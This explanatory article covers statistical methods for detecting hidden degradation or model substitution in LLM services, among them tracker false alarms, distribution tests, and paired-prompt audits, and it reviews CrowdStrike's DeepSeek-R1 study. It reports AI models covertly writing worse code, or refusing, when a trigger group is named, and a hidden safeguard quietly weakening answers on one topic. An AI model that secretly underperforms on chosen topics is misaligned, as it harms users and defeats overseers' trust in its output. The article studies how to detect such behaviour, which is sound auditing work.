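In Hacker News' *Issue*, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that the setting that hid the reasoning changed only the display, but that two other changes could have shortened the reasoning itself. On February 9, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code began letting the model set how long it thinks, and in early March the default effort was lowered. The "good" period in the logs therefore includes time before and after the launch of a new model, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the model, the thinking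 mode and the heavier workload.

Anthropic's explanation has a gap too. The estimated reasoning length had already dropped in February, before any of the three changes it later described. The analyst also wrote in the discussion that reasoning stayed short with effort at its maximum and the new thinking mode switched off. If so, neither default explains the short reasoning in those sessions. The analyst accused Anthropic of varying reasoning with load and deliberately hiding it. Anthropic denied to Axios that its changes were related to a shortage of computing power, and the logs aren't enough to establish who is right.

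Another user in the discussion reported that with effort turned up and the new thinking mode off, Claude performed as it had before March but used tokens about 40% faster. Changing a setting and looking for a recovery is a better test than comparing two months of different work. But the user knew which settings were on and gave no scores, so expectation may have affected the result. Someone else counted the swear words in their own messages, found 2.1 times as many per message as in the previous three weeks, and concluded, "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has." Axios raises the second possibility, which it calls habituation, in which people's expectations rise as they get used to a tool and they start to notice flaws that were always there.

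### Repeated looks at an unchanged model

A fixed set of tasks, run every day, doesn't depend on anyone's patience. But it gives chance a new opportunity every day. If a tester checks an unchanged model daily at the 5% significance level, and the daily results are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

About half of these alarms would be apparent improvements, which people seldom complain about, but the chance of at least one apparent decline is still 53%. If 10,000 customers each ran one such test on an unchanged service, about 250 would find a "significant" decline, and they would be the most likely to post their results.

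MarginLab runs a public tracker that tests Claude Code daily on software engineering tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. In late January 2026, according to the discussion on frontpage, it showed a statistically significant fall of about 4% over the past month. An original SWE-bench co-author commented there that the tracker seemed to use only 50 tasks and run them once a day. The site gave its daily significance threshold as plus or minus 14 points, which matches the usual formula for 50 tasks at a pass rate near one half. A commenter quoted MarginLab's published method, which tested for significant differences over a day, a week and a month, so an unchanged model had three chances to show one by luck. Another commenter asked why the chart began on January 8. If the first days were lucky, an unchanged model would seem to decline afterwards just by returning to its average.

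The SWE-bench co-author recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. In a separate exchange on Hacker News, someone who appears to run the tracker agreed that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful and said that weekly totals were more sensitive. This person said that running 50 tasks a day costs $100 to $150 in API fees. At that rate, running 300 tasks five times a day would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day.

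A small tracker can also miss real problems. In April, a sceptic in the discussion of the AMD post pointed out that MarginLab's page showed no issue, but Anthropic later confirmed several. Suppose the word limit had lowered the tracker's pass rate by 3 points. With separate tasks in each period, an 80% chance of detecting the drop would require about 4,400 tasks before the change and another 4,400 after it. At 50 tasks a day, each period would have to last 87 days, but the word limit was in use for only four. Reusing the same tasks would reduce the number needed, but hardly enough to detect the drop in four days.

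The tasks themselves may be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If a model fails the broken tasks whatever it does, its score on them can't fall, so a 6-point drop on the sound tasks lowers the overall score by only about 4 points.

The simplest standard correction for repeated looks, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 30 daily tests, the rate for each is 0.05/30, or about 0.17%, which raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 3.14. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the month at or below 5%, but on a 50-task tracker only a change of about 22 points or more would count. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It suits someone who follows many models and can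 recheck each alarm.

Both methods treat each day as a separate test, whereas a lasting decline builds up evidence from one day to the next. A sequential test uses this. Suppose the known pass rate is 60% and the tester wants to detect a fall to 54%. A running score starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.54/0.60 = 0.90, and each failure by 0.46/0.40 = 1.15. If the pass rate is still 60%, the expected multiplier is exactly 1:

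0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 1.15 = 1

If the rate has not fallen, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks it and whenever they stop. If the rate has fallen to 54%, the score will typically reach 20 after about 400 tasks, or eight days at 50 a day. The 1 in 20 limit depends on independent results and an accurate baseline. If the true rate was 57% all along, the test may well signal a decline that never happened.

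Readers of a published chart can roughly estimate how many bad days to expect from chance alone. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots each day's pass rate with a 90% interval. Even if the true rate never changed, about nine or ten of the 95 intervals should miss it. A few bad days scattered over three months would therefore be unremarkable, but ten in a row just after a software update would deserve investigation.

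### Opposite findings on Fable 5

Trackers can also disagree because they send different requests. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, the benchmark BridgeBench reported severe degradation, while Arena, which ranks models by people's choices between pairs of answers, found little. Both could have been right if Anthropic had made the model's safety filter more sensitive without changing the model itself.

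Suppose Fable 5 passes 85% of the tasks on a technical benchmark, and a stricter filter now blocks 40% of them. If the benchmark counts blocked tasks as failures, and the filter blocks easy and hard tasks at the same rate, the score falls to 51%. Now suppose the same filter blocks only 2% of the everyday prompts on a voting site, and a weaker model answers those instead. If Fable 5 used to win 60% of its comparisons and the weaker model wins 50%, the overall win rate falls to 59.8%. Distinguishing that drop from no change would take a very large number of votes.

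These numbers are invented, and a filter is only one possible explanation. A fault confined to long coding sessions could also lower scores on a technical benchmark without affecting ordinary conversation. To tell which is responsible, a tester could compare Fable 5's scores from before and after its return, using only the tasks it completed both times without a block or a fallback. If those scores match, the filter probably explains the overall drop. If they fell too, something else has changed, either in the model or in the software that serves it.

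## Testing whether a service's output distribution has changed

A benchmark scores each answer only as a pass or a fail. If a provider swaps one model for another, the wording of the answers may change a great deal while the pass rate hardly moves. Several research groups have therefore built tests that compare the text itself.

The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a reference and from the suspect endpoint. This is a two-sample problem. For a prompt x, the reference gives answer y with probability P(y | x) and the endpoint gives it with probability Q(y | x). The null hypothesis is that P and Q are the same for every prompt. The tester sees only samples, not these probabilities, and has to decide whether the two sets of samples differ more than chance would explain.

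A test can detect only differences from the reference it uses. If the developer has published the model's weights, testers can run the model on their own hardware and compare the service with that copy. Outsiders have no independent copy of a closed model such as Claude. They can compare a reseller's service with the developer's, but they can check the developer's service only against its own earlier output. That comparison can reveal a change, but it would miss a restriction that was there from the start, as the hidden safeguard on Fable 5 was.

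### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Two answers of 50 tokens are rarely identical, even when the same model wrote both, so a tester can't simply count how often each answer appears. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead measured how similar the answers are. Their similarity score, the Hamming kernel k, is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token or character. They then compared the two sets with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

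MMD = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

If both sets come from the same distribution, an answer from the reference should resemble an answer from the endpoint about as much as it resembles another from the reference, so the three terms roughly cancel. If the distributions differ, answers usually resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set, and the MMD is positive.

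Suppose the prompt asks for a three-letter animal. The reference gives "cat", "cat" and "cow", and the endpoint gives "dog", "dog" and "cow". Two copies of "cat" match in three positions, while "cat" and "cow" match in one, so the average within the reference is (3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 5/3. The average within the endpoint's answers is also 5/3, because "dog" and "cow" share their middle letter. The nine pairs that take one answer from each set have seven matches in total, an average of 7/9. The distance is therefore

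5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 7/9 = 16/9 ≈ 1.78

The tester can use a permutation test to find out whether 1.78 is large. If the null hypothesis is true, the labels "reference" and "endpoint" are arbitrary, so the tester shuffles them and recalculates the distance. Six answers can form two labelled groups of three in 20 ways, and four of those give a distance of at least 1.78. The p-value is 4/20, or 0.20, so these six answers are not enough to rule out chance. With hundreds of answers, there are too many arrangements to list, so the tester draws a thousand or so at random.

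Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves. One alteration was quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to reduce memory use and running costs. With 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations. It detected 4-bit versions of the five main models 89% to 100% of the time, but its power against 8-bit versions ranged from 8% to 100%, depending on the model.

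The Hamming kernel can miss differences between models because it only measures how often each token appears at each position. For example, if one model answers "AA" or "BB" with equal probability and another answers "AB" or "BA" with equal probability, they never give the same answer, but the MMD between them is exactly zero because both put A in each position half the time. Real models seldom differ this neatly. A more practical weakness is that one extra character at the start of an answer misaligns everything after it.

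In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, and it flagged 11 of the endpoints. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since the models are old and providers have had more than two years to change their systems. But it showed that an outsider could check a commercial service for less than a dollar per test, and that companies selling access to nominally the same model did not all provide the same output distribution.

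The survey did not show that the 11 endpoints were worse. On a set of coding problems, Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the gap in their accuracy and found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart although both failed more than 90% of the problems, because there are many ways to write a broken program. Correct answers can vary too. In the Thinking Machines experiment, eight answers in a thousand gave Feynman's birthplace as "New York City". If an update raised that number to 500, a distribution test could easily detect the change, but no answer would have become less accurate. A positive result from any test of this kind is evidence that the output differs from the reference, not that quality fell, and it doesn't identify the cause.

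### Ranking one answer among many

The Hamming test needs several answers to each prompt, and a provider that noticed the repetition could send those requests to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoided this by sending each prompt to the endpoint only once. They used prompts from real conversations, which look like ordinary traffic, and ran the reference model 100 times on each prompt on their own computer.

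They give every answer a score based on how expected its words are. At each position, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear. An answer made up entirely of first choices scores zero, and unusual choices raise the score. The tester then finds where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 local ones:

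r = (local answers with a lower score + U × local answers with an equal score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 83 local answers score lower, four tie, and U is 0.5, then r is 0.85.

If the endpoint runs the reference model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over many prompts, the values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A different model will often choose tokens that the reference considers unlikely, which pushes the values towards 1, while a more predictable version of the same model pushes them towards 0.

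The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven the values are. It sorts them from smallest to largest and compares each with the value it would have if the spacing were perfectly even:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. With four prompts, evenly spaced values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the tester instead gets 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, ω² is 0.61, above the usual 5% threshold of about 0.46. Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts.

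They also considered a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper version, and averaged each test's power over every share of diverted requests, from none to all. Against a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 2, the rank test averaged 0.39 and the Hamming test 0.21. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral, with averages below 0.1. That may not matter much to a customer if the 8-bit version writes almost the same text, though a short sample of everyday conversation can't rule out worse performance on harder tasks.

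On one commercial service, the Hamming test flagged a Mistral model in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in only 19% of trials. Zhu and colleagues found that the service was leaving out the space at the beginning of each answer. When they put the space back, the Hamming test's rate fell to 21%. A customer who trusted the original result could have mistaken the missing space for evidence of a swapped model and accused the company.

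### Comparing a service with its own past

Both tests are too expensive to repeat every hour on many endpoints, and the rank test also needs the model's weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that compares a service only with its own earlier answers and keeps the cost down by using prompts that are unusually sensitive to change.

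They look for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable first word, which they call border inputs. For two leading tokens, the probability of choosing the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is the difference between the model's raw scores for the tokens and T is the temperature. With a perfect tie, d is 0 and the model picks each token half the time. Now suppose a small change to the model makes d equal to 0.05. At temperature 1, p rises only to 51%, which would take thousands of samples to notice. At temperature 0.01 it rises to more than 99%. At a low temperature, then, a tiny change in the model can turn a coin toss into a near certainty.

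A tester can find border inputs without any knowledge of the model by sending short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping any that produce more than one answer. Limited numerical precision and rounding differences between runs make exact ties fairly common, though they would otherwise be extremely rare. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched.

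The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later collects three new answers to each. Three answers to one input would be poor evidence of a change, because an unchanged model that is evenly split between two words will give the same word all three times a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens on all five inputs is about one in a thousand.

At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, checking a model hourly this way would cost about $2.20 a year. In experiments on open models that the researchers had deliberately altered, the method scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means perfectly separating changed models from unchanged ones. The best competing method that used only the returned text cost $67 a year and scored 0.88.

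Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI had announced one of them in its public changelog, saying it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a newer, larger one. The other seven could be new models, software updates or different hardware. The method usually detected even a single step of further training, so an alarm may reflect a change that wouldn't matter to any customer.

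The method is difficult or impossible to use on some services. On Claude Fable 5.1, for example, a tester can't lower the temperature to create the sharp ties the method depends on. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester couldn't see the first word the model produced.

### Why honest providers fail these tests

A provider can run the advertised weights and still produce a different distribution of text. It may use a higher default temperature, cut off the least likely tokens before each draw, or apply a penalty that discourages the model from repeating words. It may also add a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the customer's message. A server that works with 8-bit numbers will also calculate slightly different probabilities from one that works with 16-bit numbers. Providers often don't document these choices, and few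 customers would regard most of them as cheating.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured how often such choices cause false alarms. They took five open models and changed only the system prompt, using a single blank space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." and a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. The models stayed the same, so any alarm was false as a sign that someone had replaced the model. The Hamming test raised an alarm in 10 of the 15 cases, and the rank test did so in eight. The blank space alone made the Hamming test reject three of the five models.

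Hidden differences of this kind are common. Wang and colleagues sent messages to 75 endpoints on OpenRouter and compared the number of input tokens each reported with the number they expected. They found that 44% of the endpoints did not match the model's official format. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared different providers of the same open model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart, which they attributed to differences in numerical precision and server software. If almost every pair of providers differs, a difference between one provider and a reference is hardly evidence of wrongdoing.

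Wang and colleagues tried to solve the problem by testing how models choose among software tools, which a system prompt is less likely to affect. Many models can call such tools, and when several would do the same job, models differ in how often they pick each one. A model asked to schedule a meeting might pick one calendar program 70% of the time and another 30%. A test on these choices told apart all 630 pairs of different models in the study and raised a false alarm in only one of the 15 system-prompt cases.

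A test built to ignore system prompts could miss withholding done through prompt modification, one of the methods Anthropic listed for Fable 5. Modifying the prompt can change what the model writes without changing which calendar it tends to choose. Wang and colleagues wanted to check which model a provider was running, so it made sense to ignore the prompt. A customer who wants to know whether the answers have got worse needs a different test.

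Another solution is to use a composite null hypothesis, which allows for every legitimate way of serving the same model. The tester raises an alarm only when the answers are inconsistent with all of them. In their 2024 survey, Gao and colleagues used a null with two configurations, flagging an endpoint only if it differed from the published model at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision.

Accepting a larger set of distributions as honest prevents more false alarms but makes real substitution harder to detect. For example, if honest endpoints running at different temperatures can be as far as 5 units from the reference, the alarm threshold has to be above 5. If replacing a tenth of the answers moves the distance by only 1 unit, the test will almost never detect it.

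### Counting answers that don't fit

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) looked for a way around this trade-off in *API-TAIL*, a study from TokenRhythm Technologies. They reasoned that a provider's settings shift all its answers together, whereas secretly sending some requests to another model mixes a few odd answers into an otherwise normal batch. Their test removes the shared shift and then counts the odd answers that remain.

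The tester runs the claimed model locally and uses it to score each answer from the endpoint. The surprisal of a token is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave it, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. Some passages are naturally less predictable than others, and the test allows for this by subtracting the average surprisal the model would expect at each position, H. It then divides by the standard deviation that the model's own probabilities imply:

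z = Σ (surprisal − H) / √(Σ variance)

Suppose that at each of 30 positions the model gives one token a 90% probability and another 10%. Its answers would contain three unlikely tokens on average, and an answer with exactly three has a z of 0. An answer with eight has a z of 3.04, and the model would write such an answer less than 1% of the time.

**Temperature alignment** corrects for the shared shift. If a provider uses a higher temperature than the tester assumed, its answers will contain more unlikely tokens and all the scores will rise. The tester therefore recalculates the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80, in steps of 0.01, and keeps the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. This fitted temperature also partly corrects for penalties and default prompts, even though these don't change the temperature itself.

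The test then counts the answers whose z is still above 3. To set the threshold for this count, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulated 2,000 audits of an honest service for each. They found the count that each configuration would exceed in no more than 5% of audits, and used the largest of these counts as the threshold. With 200 requests, the threshold was between five and eight answers, depending on the model and the length of its responses.

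Mei and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, each with short answers at fixed settings and with longer answers at the provider's defaults. Across 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 0.069. They judged honesty from what the providers advertised and from a brief check that the endpoints obeyed the temperature setting. If one of the 26 was quietly replacing a few answers, its low alarm rate would mean the test had missed the substitution. Still, it is reassuring that a threshold set on local simulations kept false alarms low on so many independent services.

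To measure power, they replaced 10% of the answers with real answers from another model. The table shows results for the main substitute in each setting, with 200 requests.

| Claimed model and type of answer | Highest false-alarm rate | Power against 10% substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short answers | 0.035 | 0.33 |
| Qwen, longer answers | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| Gemma, short answers | 0.003 | 0.89 |
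| Gemma, longer answers | 0.069 | 1.00 |

A power of 0.33 means that two out of three audits would miss the substitution. Doubling the number of requests raised the power to 0.62. Some substitutes were much easier to catch. When 10% of Qwen's answers came from a DeepSeek model instead, the test had a power of 1.00 in both settings.

Mei and colleagues also adapted the Hamming and rank tests to the same composite null. They made the comparison only on short answers, where both tests had zero power against 10% substitution. The older tests may still work for their original purpose, which was to detect any difference from a single reference. The new thresholds also had to allow for every difference that the legitimate settings could cause. The Hamming test had only two answers per prompt in this comparison instead of the usual ten, but a separate check on Qwen with ten answers also found zero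 power, even with a quarter of the answers replaced.

The new test almost always missed one substitute, the previous release of Qwen served from the developer's own platform. When this substitute replaced some of the longer answers, the test's power never rose above 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. When the same release came from another provider, power was 0.69 with 200 requests and 10% substitution. How a provider serves the substitute can therefore matter as much as which model it is. This weakness is a concern because a provider might plausibly substitute an older version of the same model.

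The results depend heavily on which configurations the tester counts as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues stopped counting configurations with repetition penalties as legitimate, the false-alarm rate for Qwen's own developer rose to 0.269 on short answers, apparently because the developer uses such a penalty. Another provider documented that it adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on longer ones. Whether those were false alarms depends on whether a customer who asked for Qwen should expect the provider to add a system prompt.

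A provider could also weaken its answers through a setting that looks legitimate. A default prompt requesting brief replies might be a reasonable choice for a phone app or an attempt to save money, and it would produce the same text either way. If the tester includes such a prompt in the composite null, the test will not flag it. Temperature alignment may also hide a mild weakening that affects every answer equally, since it is meant to remove shifts shared by the whole batch.

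Each audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. But the test requires the weights of the claimed model, so outsiders can't use it on Claude, GPT or Gemini.

### When only a few requests are affected

A provider that replaces 10% of answers at random will affect about 20 requests in an audit of 200. The Fable 5 safeguard was far rarer, at the estimated 0.03% of traffic that Fortune reported. In 200 requests drawn at random from that traffic, the expected number of affected answers is

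200 × 0.0003 = 0.06

About 94% of such audits would contain no affected answer at all, and no analysis of the text could find what isn't there. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the tester needs n requests, where

1 − 0.9997ⁿ = 0.95

which gives an n of about 10,000.

A tester may not recognise a substituted answer even when the sample includes one. Zhang and colleagues worked out how the number of requests needed to detect substitution grows as substitution becomes rarer. If a substituted answer often looks odd and a genuine one almost never does, the number is roughly proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the share of requests affected. They tested this by asking models for random digits, which different models produce with different biases. In most of the pairs they compared, the number of requests followed this pattern fairly closely, with about 16 needed at 20% substitution, 32 at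 10% and 64 at 5%.

The number of requests needed to detect substitution depends on ε, the share of answers that are substituted. It grows with 1/ε if genuine answers never look as odd as substituted ones, and with 1/ε² if they sometimes do. Suppose 100 requests are enough to detect 10% substitution. A share of 0.03% is about 333 times smaller, so the tester would need around 33,000 requests in the first case and 11 million in the second.

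A few affected answers are hard to recognise from the scores in API-TAIL. If z follows a normal distribution, about 0.13% of genuine answers will exceed 3 by chance, which is 13 or 14 in 10,000. Three affected answers would raise the total to 16 or 17 if they all exceeded 3, which is well within the usual variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting affected answers this rare at a 5% false-alarm rate, the tester would need about 100,000 requests. If the provider had trained a model to write plausible but mediocre text, its answers might not exceed 3 at all.

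At the prices Mei and colleagues paid, 100,000 requests would cost less than $80, so for small models getting the right prompts is harder than paying for the requests. The 0.03% figure describes Anthropic's own traffic, which only Anthropic can sample at random. Public collections of conversations may contain far fewer questions about building frontier models. Requests for random digits, or the short random prompts that Chauvin and colleagues use, would probably never set off a classifier for that topic, however many the tester sent. A tester who already suspects that a particular topic is affected can do much better by sending prompts about it.

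Ordinary prompts can reveal a change that a provider meant to confine to one subject. When Gao and colleagues gave a Llama model a little extra training on code, their test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. A provider that retrained a whole model to be worse at one subject might therefore leave traces in its answers about others. But if the server applies a low-rank add-on only to flagged requests, the unmodified model still answers everything else. Thousands of normal answers on other subjects would then be no evidence that the add-on doesn't exist.

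## Paired prompts that differ only in the suspected trigger

A tester who suspects a particular trigger can write every prompt twice, once with the trigger and once without it, and compare the answers. If the model does worse with the trigger across many tasks, and the two versions are otherwise identical, the trigger is the likely reason. This method can test even rare triggers, which random sampling of ordinary traffic would almost never catch.

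Investigators used this design to study discrimination long before anyone applied it to language models. In a housing audit, two people of different races but with similar incomes and histories ask the same landlord about the same flat. In the early 2000s, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names common among white Americans drew about 50% more calls than those with names common among Black Americans. Critics replied that some of the names might also have suggested a poorer background, so employers could have been reacting partly to class. Prompts have the same problem, since a phrase chosen to convey one fact about a user often conveys several.

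### Building the pairs

Suppose a customer suspects that a model writes less secure code for organisations in Tibet. The customer picks some coding tasks, keeps their wording the same, and adds a phrase to the system prompt saying who the code is for. In half of the prompts, the phrase is "for a bank based in Tibet".

The control prompt is harder to choose. If one prompt says "for a bank based in Tibet", leaving that phrase out of the other makes a poor control, because any added text can change what a model writes. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a single blank space in the system prompt was enough for a distribution test to detect a difference. A bank may also need different code from other customers, so the word "bank" could cause a drop in quality. "For a bank based in Nepal" is a better control because it has the same length and style and changes only the place. Several controls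 are better still, since the tester can compare them with each other. If the scores for Nepal and Bolivia differ by five points, a five-point difference between Tibet and Nepal is weak evidence that Tibet is a trigger.

Sometimes the suspected trigger is the subject of the task, as it was with the hidden safeguard on Fable 5, so the tester can't vary one without the other. The closest substitute is a task that could belong to either subject. A tester might plant a bug in a program that spreads calculations over many machines, then present it once as part of training a language model and once as part of a weather simulation. The two versions would need the same repair and differ only in their comments and variable names. If the model repaired the weather version far more often, that would be good evidence of a trigger. Equal scores would be weaker evidence against one, because the classifier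 might not have recognised such a small exercise as frontier development.

The tester should run each prompt several times and shuffle the two versions together. If all the controls run on Monday and all the trigger prompts on Tuesday, a server fault on Tuesday will look like an effect of the trigger.

Whoever grades the answers shouldn't know which version of the prompt produced them. With code this takes care, since models often put the customer's name in comments and page titles. Human and language model graders may both judge the same flaw more harshly if they see the name of a banned group. Automatic tests that run the program and try to break into it avoid this problem.

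Before seeing any results, the tester should also decide how to score answers, which comparisons to make and how to treat refusals. Testing a dozen triggers with three scoring methods gives 36 results, of which one or two will probably be "significant" by chance. A tester who chooses the scoring method afterwards can easily end up reporting one of those.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

Imagine 200 coding tasks, each run once in each version. The model passes 140 of them (70%) without the trigger and 126 (63%) with it. The results break down as follows:

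| | Passes without the trigger | Fails without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with the trigger | 118 | 8 |
| Fails with the trigger | 22 | 52 |

The 118 tasks that the model passed both times and the 52 that it failed both times say nothing about which version is worse. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 30. If the trigger has no effect, a task that passes once and fails once is equally likely to have failed in either version, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 30 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 8, in either direction:

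p = 2 × [C(30, 0) + C(30, 1) + … + C(30, 8)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.016

Here C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 30. A result of 0.016 is below the usual 5% threshold.

A tester who ignored the pairing would compare 70% of one set of 200 with 63% of another. The standard error would be 4.7 points and the p-value about 0.14, so the tester would find no statistically significant difference in the same answers.

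When each prompt runs several times, the tester can average the runs for each version of a task and subtract one average from the other to get a single difference per task. If the trigger does nothing, the sign of each difference is arbitrary. The tester can therefore flip the signs at random thousands of times and see how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one. Fifty tasks run five times each count as 50 pieces of evidence in this test, not 250, which is appropriate if the tester wants to draw conclusions about coding in general.

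### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

The best-known use of paired prompts to look for hidden degradation is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights. It ran the weights directly instead of using DeepSeek's app or API, so a hidden prompt or routing rule on DeepSeek's servers could not have affected the answers.

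CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories and varied only the end of a one-line system prompt. The line could name a type of customer, such as a healthcare provider, a place or group, such as Taiwan or Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), or both. CrowdStrike tried 121 configurations and ran every task five times under each, for 250 answers per configuration and 30,250 in all. A language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

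With no trigger, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did, a relative increase of 43%. CrowdStrike also reported that mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code. CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model to do this.

The figure of 27.2% is exactly 68 answers out of 250, so it apparently comes from a single configuration. If that rate and the 19% baseline come from independent samples of 250, the p-value for the difference is about 0.03. That would be significant at the usual 5% level if Tibetan control systems were the only comparison, but with 121 comparisons, about six should reach that level by chance alone. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/121, or about 0.0004. Even if the 19% baseline were known exactly, the p-value would be about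 0.002, which is still above that threshold. CrowdStrike mentions no correction for multiple comparisons.

The effect could still be real. A paired analysis might give a smaller p-value, though it would need results for each task. Significant results that arose by chance should also be scattered across all the configurations, including those about retailers and car makers as well as Uyghurs and Tibetans. If nearly all of them involved topics that Beijing considers sensitive, chance would be a poor explanation. CrowdStrike could test this directly by pooling answers. If it combined Tibet with ten types of customer, it would have 2,500 answers that mention Tibet and 2,500 that don't, and could make one comparison instead of ten.

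The choice of control is a more serious problem. The prompt about a Tibetan control system differs from the baseline in both place and type of customer. Figures that CrowdStrike gave the Washington Post two months earlier make it possible to separate the two effects. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, industrial control systems were the riskiest type of request, with flaws in 22.8% of the answers (57 of 250), apparently when the prompt named no group. Adding Tibet raises that rate by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 8.2 over the original baseline, and the p-value is about 0.26. Nearly half of the reported increase therefore seems to come from the industrial setting.

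The study's largest effect is harder to dismiss as noise but less informative about Chinese politics. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports a rate of 42.1% when the request said the control system was for the Islamic State. Western governments treat the Islamic State as a terrorist organisation too, so a model could write worse code for it without having learned anything particular to China.

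DeepSeek-R1 also refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State and 45% of those for Falun Gong, which complicates any comparison of the code it did write. For example, if half of 100 tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of a flaw, and half are hard, with a 30% chance, the average is 20%. If the model refuses 45 of the easy tasks for one group, the average for the remaining 55 is 28%, even though the code for each task is no worse. The Tibet figure doesn't have this problem, because the model didn't refuse requests from Tibet.

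The refusals are much clearer evidence of a trigger. The Western models in the study almost always wrote code for Falun Gong. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code, and then replied only that it couldn't help. Since CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, the refusals must come from the model.

CrowdStrike checked its grader against a human on 85 answers and found it 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random grading errors would make a real effect look smaller. If the grader mislabeled 9% of vulnerable answers and 9% of safe ones, a true gap of 10 points would show up as 8.2. But errors that depended on who the code was for could create a gap where none exists, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the grader could see that information.

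In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur group, using a prompt that combined several triggers. The resulting site left its administration panel open to anyone, and every repetition had severe flaws. The control, a website for football fans, had milder flaws. CrowdStrike gives no rates for the football site, and the longer prompt makes it hard to tell which of its details mattered.

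### Attempts to reproduce the result

At least two groups have tried and failed to reproduce the effect in DeepSeek-R1. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, is the more detailed account. Its first experiment used two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, with five runs each, and a language model graded the code from 1 to 5. There was no noticeable difference between the three conditions.

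On its own, this null result is weak evidence against the effect CrowdStrike reported. With 100 answers per condition, the experiment had roughly a 28% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. Even if both measured rates had been 19%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have run from about −11 to +11 points, which includes the reported effect.

It is weaker still because, as a commenter noticed, about 85% of the code counted as vulnerable even without a trigger. A 43% relative increase from that level would exceed 100%. The odds (vulnerable answers divided by secure ones) can still rise, and in CrowdStrike's data they rose by a factor of about 1.6. The same factor would raise 85% to only 90%, and an experiment of this size would detect that about 19% of the time. The commenter first suspected the grader, then read some of the code and agreed that it was insecure. The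 tasks or the cut-off for "vulnerable" must therefore have differed considerably from CrowdStrike's, but CrowdStrike published few details of either.

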